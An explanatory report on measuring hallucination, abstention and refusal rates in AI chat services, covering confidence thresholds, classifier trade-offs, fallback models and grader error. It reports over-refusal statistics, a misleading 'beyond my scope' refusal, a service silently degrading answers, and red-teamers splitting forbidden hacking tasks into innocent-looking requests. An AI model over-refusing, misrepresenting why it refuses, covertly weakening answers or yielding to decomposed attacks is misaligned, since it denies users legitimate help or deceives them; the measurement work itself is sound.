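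Evaluators can also apply the penalty to existing results. The invented assistant has 800 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so at a threshold of 90% it scores 800 − 9 × 60 = 260. At 95%, which deducts 19 points per error, it scores −340 and would have done better by declining every question. Any service breaks even when the threshold equals its accuracy on attempted answers, which is 93.0% for this assistant.

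The threshold can also change the ranking. On SimpleQA at a threshold of 50%, gpt-5-thinking scores 15 points per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51. At 75%, the scores are −65, −56 and −201. gpt-5-thinking-mini overtakes gpt-5-thinking at a threshold of about 70%. These scores are only illustrative, since a model told the penalty in advance might have abstained more often.

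This is why OpenAI's researchers want the threshold to appear in the instructions. Without it, a model that often abstains and one that rarely does can each score best under some penalty, so nobody can say which is better overall. If the threshold is stated, a single model could do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. AA-Omniscience subtracts one point per error, which amounts to a threshold of 50%, but its instructions say only that abstaining is better than being wrong. A model could reasonably follow those instructions by abstaining whenever its confidence was below 80%, and it would lose points by answering too rarely.

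The researchers also want the penalty added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. They argue that a separate hallucination test would have little influence if most other tests continued to reward guessing. Some exams for people, such as India's engineering entrance exam, already deduct marks for wrong answers, and the American SAT used to.

### Objections to the penalty

Penalizing wrong answers can make a model that declines to answer look better than it should. When AA-Omniscience appeared, a model that never answered would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for an error. By OpenAI's formula, that would lower the confidence above which answering raises a model's expected score from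 50% to 33%, which would encourage answers that are more likely wrong than right. The problem has shrunk as models have improved, because a score of 0 is now far below the leader's 67.

Guessing is also useful in some kinds of work. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement for its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that models should never make up facts but that an attempt that might fail can be worthwhile when coding new features. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, single out SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, as a benchmark that should adopt confidence thresholds. A low threshold makes sense if a programmer can run a repair against good tests, because a failed attempt then wastes little more than time, but a higher one makes sense if nobody will check the code. The proposal can accommodate both cases only if the benchmark's designers know which one they are testing.

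Any choice of threshold will look arbitrary, but the researchers reply that even a random threshold allows fair grading if the model is given it beforehand. That works for a benchmark, which is meant to compare models, but a provider must still decide how cautious its service should be with real users.

The researchers accept that giving a model a search tool reduces hallucinations, but a search can fail to find a reliable answer, and right-or-wrong scoring then still rewards a guess. Search also does not help with every kind of mistake. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the question contains everything needed to answer it.

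Scoring every reply as right, wrong or "I don't know" also overlooks much of what can make an answer good, such as hedging, leaving out a doubtful detail or asking what the user meant. The researchers call their own three categories a "false trichotomy" but consider them better than only right and wrong.

### Calibration

The penalty works only if a model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. About 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right, and the same should hold at every other confidence level. The statistician Philip Dawid set out this requirement for weather forecasters in 1982, and it extends from probability forecasts to every kind of answer.

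It is not enough for average confidence to match average accuracy. A model could be right 70% of the time and have an average confidence of 70%, but be overconfident about medicine and underconfident about geography. (OpenAI's mathematical result about sorting statements needs only a weak form of calibration, which checks the match at a single cutoff.)

A calibrated model can still make many mistakes. If it answers every question with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but 40% of its answers are wrong. Its confidence also can't help it decide which questions to decline, because that confidence is the same for every question. To abstain well, a model needs higher confidence on the answers it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

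A model can avoid errors without being perfectly calibrated. OpenAI's researchers describe a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, so they reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable for every language model. But the system could not answer most of what people ask a chatbot.

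Most chatbots do not attach a percentage to each answer, so the researchers suggest testing "behavioral calibration". A tester asks the same questions at several stated confidence thresholds and compares the model's answers. At a threshold of 90%, at least about 90% of the answers it gives should be right. At 50%, it should attempt more questions and still be right at least half the time. If it attempts the same questions at every threshold, it is not responding to the instruction, however accurate it is.

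### Trading errors against abstentions

A provider that can estimate the confidence of each answer can choose how many requests its service attempts. Suppose the invented assistant currently abstains when its confidence is below 60%. The provider sorts the assistant's answers by confidence and works out what would have happened at other cutoffs. It also checks the answers the assistant would have given to the 70 requests it abstained on, and finds that 28 would have been right and 42 wrong. The 20 over-refusals remain unanswered at every cutoff.

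| Answer only if confidence is at least | Requests answered, of 950 | Right | Wrong | Wrong, of attempted answers | Wrong, of non-correct responses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 600 (63%) | 588 | 12 | 2.0% | 3% |
| 80% | 760 (80%) | 729 | 31 | 4.1% | 14% |
| 60% (current) | 860 (91%) | 800 | 60 | 7.0% | 40% |
| No minimum | 930 (98%) | 828 | 102 | 11.0% | 84% |

A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate of attempted answers against the share of requests answered. The curve slopes upward here because the assistant's less confident answers are more often wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the curve would be flat at 11%, and abstaining would reduce the number of errors only by reducing the number of answers. The curve depends on how the answers rank by confidence, so an overconfident model can still have a good curve if it is least confident about the answers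 it gets wrong.

As the cutoff rises, more right answers are lost for each error avoided. Raising it from 60% to 80% removes 29 wrong answers and 71 right ones, or about 2.4 right answers for each wrong one. Raising it from 80% to 95% removes another 19 wrong answers and 141 right ones, or about 7.4 for each wrong one. Whether a higher cutoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. If an error does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, the 80% cutoff is the best of the four, with a score of 605 against 560 for the current one. This matches OpenAI's formula, in which a threshold of 80% corresponds to a penalty of 4.

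The hallucination rate among non-correct responses ranges from 3% to 84% in the table, although the assistant has the same knowledge in every row. A provider could therefore announce a large fall in this rate after changing only the cutoff. Better training or a search tool, by contrast, could reduce the assistant's errors at every share of requests answered.

One result per model is not enough to tell these two kinds of change apart. Per 1,000 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong answers than Fable 5. Fable 5 might have produced the same result by guessing on 36 more questions and getting half of them right. The difference could also reflect new knowledge combined with a greater tendency to guess. To find out, a tester would have to get Fable 5 to attempt 93.4% of the questions, as Fable 5.1 did, and then compare the two models' errors.

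## Refusal rates: two opposite errors

The invented assistant's 65 refusals in 1,000 requests make a refusal rate of 6.5%, but that figure combines 20 over-refusals with 45 correct refusals and leaves out the 5 missed refusals. Each error needs its own rate:

**over-refusal rate = refused requests that deserved an answer / all requests that deserved an answer = 20/950 = 2.1%**

**missed-refusal rate = forbidden requests the service complied with / all forbidden requests = 5/50 = 10%**

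If the provider divided both errors by all 1,000 requests, the rate of missed refusals would be only 0.5%, and few readers would guess that the service answered one in ten harmful requests.

Many providers screen requests with a classifier, a model that scores how likely a request is to break a rule. The service then blocks any request that scores above a cutoff. Suppose the provider tries a looser cutoff and a stricter one:

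| Filter setting | Harmless requests refused, of 950 | Harmful requests answered, of 50 | All refusals, of 1,000 | Share of refusals that were mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loose | 5 (0.5%) | 15 (30%) | 40 (4.0%) | 13% |
| Current | 20 (2.1%) | 5 (10%) | 65 (6.5%) | 31% |
| Strict | 95 (10.0%) | 1 (2%) | 144 (14.4%) | 66% |

The strict setting stops four more harmful requests than the current one, but it also refuses 75 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile may depend on how harmful the four requests were, since helping someone make a nerve agent is far more serious than writing a rude poem.

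The last column also depends on how rare harmful requests are. If only 5 in every 1,000 requests were harmful and the current filter kept the same two error rates, about 82% of its refusals would be mistakes, because it would wrongly refuse about as many harmless requests as before but correctly refuse far fewer harmful ones.

The trade-off also appears in real products. Anthropic ran hacking-related tests of its programming tool, Claude Code, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. As with the confidence cutoff for abstentions, reducing both errors at once takes better training or a better classifier.

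### Replies that are hard to classify

Both rates depend on a grader being able to tell a refusal from an answer, but many replies are partly both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a test of political balance with 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing sides. Fable 5 had a higher refusal rate than other recent Claude models, but most of the replies counted as refusals were only partial refusals. Often the user had requested a one-sided essay and the model wrote a brief outline followed by counterarguments.

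In its test of covert influence campaigns, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, instead counts partial help as harmful, even if the model doesn't finish the job. The two rules are compatible because both count a partial answer against the model, but the same kind of reply is a refusal in one test and compliance in the other.

Some replies begin with a refusal and then help anyway. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injecting a drug, then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's grader marked many such replies as harmful, although many of them discouraged drug use. A doctor who works with addicts might well have considered them good answers. Anthropic calls its grading deliberately conservative, so its figures probably overstate how often the model causes real harm.

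Adding warnings to an answer does not make it a refusal. Anthropic's testers asked the model behind Fable 5 for the warning signs that an adult is grooming a child, information that could help a parent but also an abuser. The model recognized the risk but only added caveats, and its reply still included example phrases for different grooming tactics. In a few other cases, the final reply correctly withheld sensitive material, but the summary of the model's reasoning, also visible to users, revealed it. A grader who read only the final replies would have recorded these as correct refusals.

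An evasion gives the user something other than what they asked for, such as a paragraph on the value of accountants when the question was about tax rates. It counts as a refusal only if a rule caused it, and the provider may have to check its logs to find out.

Harm can also accumulate over several requests that are each acceptable. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, split forbidden hacking tasks into requests that looked defensive or educational. Fable 5.1 answered them, as Anthropic's policy allows. In four sessions, the testers got a working attack after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. A request-by-request count would show no missed refusals in those sessions.

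In most of these cases, the grader can ignore the wording and judge what the user received. A harmless request counts as an over-refusal if the user got nothing usable because of a rule, and a harmful request counts as a missed refusal if any part of the response, including visible reasoning, helped with the harm. Partial answers to harmless requests should be reported separately because they are more useful than no answer.

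### When the refusal itself misleads

In January 2025 the *Guardian* asked DeepSeek's chatbot what happened at Tiananmen Square on June 4, 1989, when Chinese troops crushed pro-democracy protests. The chatbot replied, "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." The newspaper also reported that a user watched the app write an answer about free speech in China and then remove it, which suggests that a filter outside the model deleted it.

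"Beyond my current scope" suggests that the chatbot is unable to answer. If a rule blocked the answer, the reply misleads the user about why. The user cannot tell whether to rephrase the question, try another service or conclude that the chatbot has no information. DeepSeek could respond that "scope" also covers what a service permits, so the sentence is not plainly false, and a claim-by-claim fact-checker might pass it. A provider can count such a reply as a refusal and also flag it as misleading.

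Whether a refusal counts as an over-refusal depends on whose rules apply. Chinese standards require services to refuse a minimum share of forbidden questions, so a tester applying them could record as correct a refusal that a history student in Rome would call an over-refusal. An over-refusal rate therefore means little unless the provider states which rules the grader applied.

A service can also weaken an answer without refusing, and refusal counts don't include such replies. At its launch in June 2026, Fable 5 weakened its answers to some requests about building large AI models. Data Science Dojo, a training company, explains that the service reduced its own effectiveness, for example by altering the prompt, and users got a worse answer with no sign that anything had happened. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic.

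Two days after the launch, Anthropic's revised system card described a visible safeguard instead, which passes such requests to an older model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's apology, which called the invisible version "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic had chosen it because invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly and catch few harmless requests. Visible ones are easier to work around, so the company warned that keeping them robust would mean more false positives (harmless requests that a classifier blocks), and therefore more over-refusal, until its classifiers improved.

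### Testing with harmless and harmful requests

To measure both errors, testers need one set of requests that a model should answer and another that it should refuse. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous and 200 contrasting prompts that are dangerous. One harmless prompt is about how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a program, and a model that refuses because of the word "kill" fails it. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright and another 22% in part.

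OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues released in 2024, applied the same idea on a much larger scale. The researchers used language models to rewrite harmful requests as 80,000 harmless ones that still looked suspicious. They added 600 harmful prompts so that a model couldn't get a perfect result by answering everything. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too.

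Anthropic's current tests also pair a set of harmful prompts with a set of benign ones, covering 16 policy areas, such as illegal drugs and violence, in seven languages. For the harmful set, Anthropic reports the share of replies that did not help with the harm, whether the model refused or redirected the user to something safer. For the benign set, it reports the share of prompts that the model declined to engage with. The table shows results from the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1, the version before the current Fable 5.2. The harmless-response rates are subtracted from 100% so that lower is better in every column.

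| Model | Harmful replies, API | Over-refusals, API | Harmful replies, chat app | Over-refusals, chat app |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 0.09% | 1.46% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.59% | 0.80% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% | 0.46% | 0.59% |

Anthropic ran the API tests without a system prompt and the chat tests with the one its app uses. For all four models, the app's instructions reduced harmful replies and increased over-refusals. But one model can make fewer of both errors than another. Fable 5 did better than Sonnet 5 in all four columns.

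The system prompt reduces Fable 5.1's rate of harmful replies by nearly five percentage points and increases its rate of over-refusals by a third of a point. The benefit is less clear with a realistic mix of requests, because the total number of errors would rise. Given 950 harmless requests and 50 harmful ones, Fable 5.1 would produce about 2.7 harmful replies and no over-refusals through the API, compared with 0.2 harmful replies and 3.2 over-refusals in the app. This calculation exaggerates the over-refusals, because all of Anthropic's benign prompts touch on sensitive subjects and most real requests do not.

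Results from different system cards are hard to compare. The June card gives Fable 5 a harmful-reply rate of 1.49% in the chat app, while the September card gives the same model 0.46%. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates to the tests.

Single prompts are easier to handle than long conversations. Anthropic also tests long conversations, in which a model plays a user who gradually reveals a harmful aim or a personal crisis. In those about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases (±14 points) through the API and 94% (±7 points) with the app's system prompt. A flat refusal can be a serious failure in these conversations, because a person in distress needs a supportive reply and a route to human help.

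### From refusals to safe completions

Refusal rates have also become harder to interpret because OpenAI changed what it trains its models to do. According to the GPT-5 system card, earlier models learned either to help fully or to refuse, depending on whether the request seemed allowed. This worked for openly malicious requests but not well for "dual-use" ones, which can serve good or bad ends. The model cannot check, for instance, whether a question about how a virus spreads comes from a nurse or a terrorist.

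OpenAI's alternative, safe completion, is based on whether the reply is safe rather than on a guess about the user's intent. The model is supposed to give as much help as it safely can, perhaps by explaining a subject in general terms without the steps that would make the answer dangerous. It can still refuse if no useful answer would be safe.

Suppose the invented assistant adopts this approach and gives safe general information in reply to 20 of the 45 harmful requests it used to refuse. Its refusal rate for harmful requests falls from 90% to 50%, but it still gives harmful help in only five cases. A provider that uses safe completions therefore has to count harmful help directly, because a reply that isn't a refusal may still be safe.

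OpenAI uses an automated grader to check that a model did not produce unsafe output ("not_unsafe") and that it complied with harmless requests ("not_overrefuse"). A refusal and a safe partial answer can both pass the "not_unsafe" check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra gave safer replies to unsafe requests and refused fewer harmless ones than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gives no rates.

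OpenAI still reports refusal rates for requests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These prompts are attacks, so the figures do not show how often Astra refuses ordinary users. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The same model can therefore over-refuse some users more often than others, and an average over all users will hide the difference.

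### Blocks and fallbacks outside the model

Anthropic measured Fable 5.1's 0% over-refusal rate without the extra safeguards used in production, so the figure leaves out any harmless requests that a classifier blocks. The company reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers block less defensive security work, such as fixing known flaws, than Fable 5's did, but more than those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. It accepted these extra false positives because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking. Sonnet 5's looser safeguards failed to catch all the forbidden requests to find flaws in compiled programs, work that Anthropic considers more useful to attackers than to defenders.

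When a service blocks a request, it may pass it to another, usually weaker, model instead of refusing. At launch, Anthropic's apps did this automatically for Fable 5 and showed the user a notice that Claude Opus 4.8 had answered. The API blocked the request and returned a reason by default, but developers could turn the fallback on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar difference between products. The two are the same model, but Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organizations can apply for access to Mythos.

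Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's argument that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal. That is probably true for most users, but it leaves open how to count the answer. Suppose the invented provider passes its 20 over-refused requests to an older model, which gets 14 right and 4 wrong and abstains on 2. The over-refusal rate falls to zero and accuracy over all answerable requests rises from 84.2% to 85.7%, while wrong answers rise from 60 to 64. These figures correctly describe the service as a whole, but they don't show that 20 people did not get the model they had chosen. The provider can grade the final answers as usual and report a separate fallback rate of 2.1%.

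When a service passes a harmful request to an older fallback model, that model's answer needs grading too, because it may comply. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. paddo also notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because the cyber safeguards triggered on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking.

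### How often did Fable 5's safeguards trigger?

At launch in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the figure at less than 5% of sessions on average and warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Outside testers got higher figures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, collected results from several, including Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work.

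| Measured by | What it counted | Share that triggered the safeguards |
|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic | Users' sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Graduate-level science questions | At least 38% |

The last figure follows from two scores that Vals AI published for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. The 37.6-point gap comes from refused questions that Opus answered correctly, so the safeguards must have blocked at least 37.6% of the test.

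The mix of requests explains much of the difference between the rates. Most of the fallbacks that Artificial Analysis recorded were on science questions, which are common in benchmarks and presumably rarer in ordinary use. Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. An average of under 5% can therefore be accurate for Anthropic's users as a group but useless for predicting how often a biologist's requests will be refused.

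The units also differ. A single trigger counts the whole session, just as a single wrong claim counts against a whole response. If each session had ten requests, each with an independent 0.5% chance of a trigger, 4.9% of sessions would include at least one. Anthropic's rate per request may therefore be well below its rate per session, which would make the gap with the benchmarks larger than it looks.

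Each of the four figures mixes justified blocks with mistakes, so none is an over-refusal rate. Anthropic's standard benign test would not have revealed the problem either. On that test, Fable 5 had an over-refusal rate of 0.01% through the API with its classifiers and fallback switched on. The test's prompts covered different subjects, and it would not count a blocked prompt as a refusal if Opus 4.8 answered it, because the user still got a reply.

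Vals AI's two GPQA scores for Fable 5 reflect two ways of using it. Someone using Anthropic's app, where the fallback was automatic, could expect something like the 93.18% score, which ranked second among the models tested. A developer using the API with its default settings was closer to the 55.56% score, which ranked 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, the two scores were nearly the same (75.14% and 74.92%).

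Agents' Last Exam instead separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The pass rates were 22.8% and 17.6% respectively. Excluding the diverted tasks gives a better measure of Fable 5 itself, but it also removes the subjects in which users are most likely to trigger the safeguards. The fallback may not account for the whole gap between the two rates, because the diverted tasks may have been harder.

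Estimating false positives requires questions that the service plainly should answer, so that every block counts as a mistake. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, to compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.8. The study warns that its rates may go out of date, because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model. Anthropic did so within two months. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The model's name stayed the same, so a biologist who looked up its refusal rate in August could easily have found an outdated one from June.

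## Estimating the rates from live traffic

A provider can't grade every answer its service gives, so it grades a sample and estimates the rates from that. It has to decide which answers the rate should describe, draw a sample of them, remove personal data, split the answers into claims, grade the claims, correct for the grader's mistakes and work out how uncertain the result is.

### Which answers the rate describes

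For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the programming tool Codex, as well as conversations with attached files, which their software could not yet process. They acknowledge that their estimates mainly describe the conversations that remained.

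These exclusions would affect an estimated hallucination rate. A model can contradict an uploaded document, so a sample without attachments will miss many errors of that kind. A lawyer who uploads contracts to an Enterprise account would be excluded for both the attachments and the account type.

The provider must also choose between sampling replies and sampling users. Suppose 90 people ask one question each and get wrong answers 10% of the time, while 10 heavy users ask 31 questions each and get wrong answers 2% of the time. Of the 400 replies, 3.8% are wrong, but the average user's error rate is 9.2%. Williams and colleagues sampled individual user messages and graded the reply to each, which gives heavy users more weight. This weighting is correct for a rate per reply, but the result is a poor measure of a typical person's experience.

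A measured rate also depends on when the traffic was sampled. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. A rate from a single week could therefore mislead, even if the provider has graded thousands of answers.

### Drawing the sample

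The simplest sampling method gives every answer the same chance of selection, but it yields few answers on less common topics. If a tenth of the invented assistant's answers are about health, a random sample of 860 answers would include about 86 on health.

The provider could instead draw 500 health answers and 500 others. If 80 of the health answers and 30 of the others are wrong, the two error rates are 16% and 6%. Pooling the groups gives 11%, which is too high for the service as a whole because health makes up half the sample but only a tenth of the traffic. Weighting each rate by its share of traffic fixes this:

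**0.1 × 16% + 0.9 × 6% = 7.0%**

The provider gets a much better estimate for health and a slightly worse overall estimate, which has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points instead of the 1.6 that 1,000 random answers would give. The provider also needs accurate weights, and any software that sorts requests by topic will put some under the wrong topic. The same method suits harmful requests, which make up only 50 of the invented assistant's 1,000 requests.

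### Removing personal data

Before OpenAI used any conversations, its software removed account identifiers and other identifying information. This protects users, but it can introduce errors that were not in the original reply. Suppose the software deletes the name of a user's employer from the question but misses it in the reply. The grader then sees an employer named only in the reply and marks it as invented.

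In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but the company believes that removing personal data may have produced false positives and affected the two models differently. If it had affected both equally, both rates would have been too high, but the comparison might still have been fair.

Removing names can also hide errors, since nobody can check a biography without knowing whose it is. A provider could measure both effects by writing conversations with made-up personal details and grading them before and after the software processes them.

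### Splitting answers into claims

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, used a model to split 170 answers from eleven other models into 1,913 claims. The model divided each sentence, replaced pronouns with names, restored missing times and causes, added context, and checked that each claim was verifiable. Three professional annotators then labeled each claim. The questions were about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

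The annotators found evidence for 929 claims and against 250. They could not settle another 559, and the remaining 175 were opinions or other statements that nobody could call true or false. The error rate depends heavily on what happens to the 559:

| Treatment of unsettled claims | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leave them out | 250 / 1,179 | 21% |
| Count them as not wrong | 250 / 1,738 | 14% |
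| Count them as wrong | 809 / 1,738 | 47% |

A provider that excludes uncheckable claims from its error rate should publish how many it excluded, because a model could lower that rate by making claims that are harder to check.

Only a quarter of the claims directly answered the user's question. One user asked whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, and a model wrongly replied that there is normally a fee. A claim-level error rate gives that mistake the same weight as a wrong detail about the hospital.

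Claims can also be true but irrelevant. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that widely used scoring systems give credit for any claim with supporting evidence, even if it is irrelevant to the prompt. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points for models that gave long answers.

### Human and machine graders

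Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 per claim on human graders. At that price, checking 400 answers of seven claims each would cost $21,000.

People who check claims also disagree with each other. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), annotators agreed 72% of the time on whether evidence supported a scientific claim. Some of that agreement was chance, since two people who mark most claims as true will often give the same answer anyway. On a scale that allows for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.30. Experts who checked news claims for *NewsBench* (2026) scored 0.39 on a similar scale. One of the claims was about what "most states" openly say, and experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence that requires. The project's most senior experts settled the final labels.

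Graders can agree much more often when they work from the same evidence. Two more annotators relabeled 50 of Niwa and colleagues' claims using the passages behind the original judgments, and all three sets of labels matched for 94% of them. But shared evidence can also make a grader look better than it is. In the study of scientific claims, an automated grader agreed with people 69% of the time, and the researchers warn that these people had relied mainly on the grader's own search results.

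A model with web access can check far more claims than people can. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models each agreed with two human annotators on 80% to 95% of claims. Some disagreements were about standards rather than facts. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly.

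OpenAI's GPT-5 grader agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims, and OpenAI concluded that the grader catches more errors than they do. This is plausible, because a person with limited time may miss an error that a model finds by searching. If OpenAI is right, the human labels are not a reliable standard either, and a provider that treated them as the truth would count some of the grader's correct flags as false alarms.

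The 75% figure is also a poor guide to how the grader performs on ordinary traffic. In OpenAI's test of four models, the grader marked between 4.5% and 12.9% of claims as wrong. If people had checked a random sample of those claims, 25% disagreement would mean that they found errors the grader had missed in at least 12% of the claims. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's conclusion that the grader catches more errors than people do. The sample probably contained an unusually large share of suspected errors, but OpenAI does not describe how it chose the claims. People also assessed only the claims that the grader had extracted, so the check could not detect claims the grader had overlooked.

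Graders are less reliable on some kinds of claims than on others. In *LLMpedia* (2026), people and a model grader agreed least on claims the grader had marked as refuted, because a source that contradicts a claim is easily confused with one that never mentions it. All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate at checking claims that directly answered the question than at checking supplementary ones. The correct answers to 46% of the questions could change over time, so a provider that grades March's answers in June must check them against the facts as they stood in March.

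Scores can depend more on the grader than on the model. Amatya and colleagues compared five training methods intended to make models more factual, and found that changing the grader or the source of evidence affected the scores more than any of the methods did. A provider that replaces its grader therefore needs to regrade some old answers with the new grader before it can say whether the service has improved.

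### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Overall agreement is a poor guide to whether a grader will give the right rate. If 2% of a service's answers are wrong, a useless grader that passes everything is correct 98% of the time. The provider needs to know both the share of wrong answers that the grader catches and the share of right answers that it wrongly flags.

Suppose a grader flags 80% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones. The service has given 10,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong.

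| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 160 | 294 | 454 |
| Passed | 40 | 9,506 | 9,546 |
| **Total** | **200** | **9,800** | **10,000** |

The measured error rate is 4.5%, more than double the true 2%. The grader misses 40 errors but wrongly flags 294 correct answers, because correct answers are so much more common than errors that even a small percentage of them outnumbers the missed errors.

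The provider can work backwards from the reported rate. Let e be the true error rate, s the share of wrong answers that the grader catches and f the share of right answers that it wrongly flags. The flagged answers are the caught errors plus the false alarms:

**flagged share = s × e + f × (1 − e)**

Collecting the terms in e gives

**flagged share = f + (s − f) × e**

and solving for e gives

**e = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)**

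In the example, this is (4.54% − 3%) / (80% − 3%) = 1.54 / 77 = 2.0%. The formula dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

Whether an imperfect grader overstates or understates the error rate depends on how many answers are wrong. This one would report the right rate if 13% of answers were wrong, because its missed errors and false alarms would cancel out. Above 13%, it would report too few errors, and below it, too many. *LLMpedia* found that its grader's disagreements with people largely canceled out in the totals, but a grader whose mistakes cancel out on one service may report the wrong rate on another with a different error rate.

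To estimate s and f, the provider has people grade a set of answers that the grading model has also graded. The set must include answers that the model passed. People who review only flagged answers will find that 65% of the flags are false alarms (294 of 454), but they will not see the 40 errors that the model missed.

Reusing these figures for a different model can give wrong results. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested graders on answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, one grader had an s − f of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish right from wrong answers when grading Gemma. In one biology comparison, correcting both models' scores with the same grader figures ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the grader on each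 model before relying on shared figures.

### How uncertain is the rate?

If a provider grades 400 answers and finds 20 wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, but another 400 answers would probably give a slightly different figure. The method for calculating a 95% confidence interval would produce a range containing the true rate for about 95 of every 100 such samples.

The Wilson interval works well for small percentages. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

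**[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)**

For 20 wrong answers in 400, this gives an interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%, which extends further above 5% than below it. A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 2.9% to 7.1%, but it fails when there are no errors because the interval is then 0% to 0%.

The Wilson intervals for the invented assistant's rates differ greatly in width:

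| Rate | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong, of attempted answers | 60 / 860 | 7.0% | 5.5% to 8.9% |
| Over-refusals | 20 / 950 | 2.1% | 1.4% to 3.2% |
| Missed refusals | 5 / 50 | 10% | 4.3% to 21.4% |

The provider sampled 1,000 requests but estimated its missed-refusal rate from only 50 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be half or twice the estimate. Sampling 500 health answers instead of 86 narrows the interval from about 10%–25% to 13%–19%.

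When a sample contains no errors, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the error rate: 3 divided by the sample size. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An error-free sample of 300 is therefore evidence that the rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. The rule assumes that the grader catches every error. If the grader catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to 1.25%.

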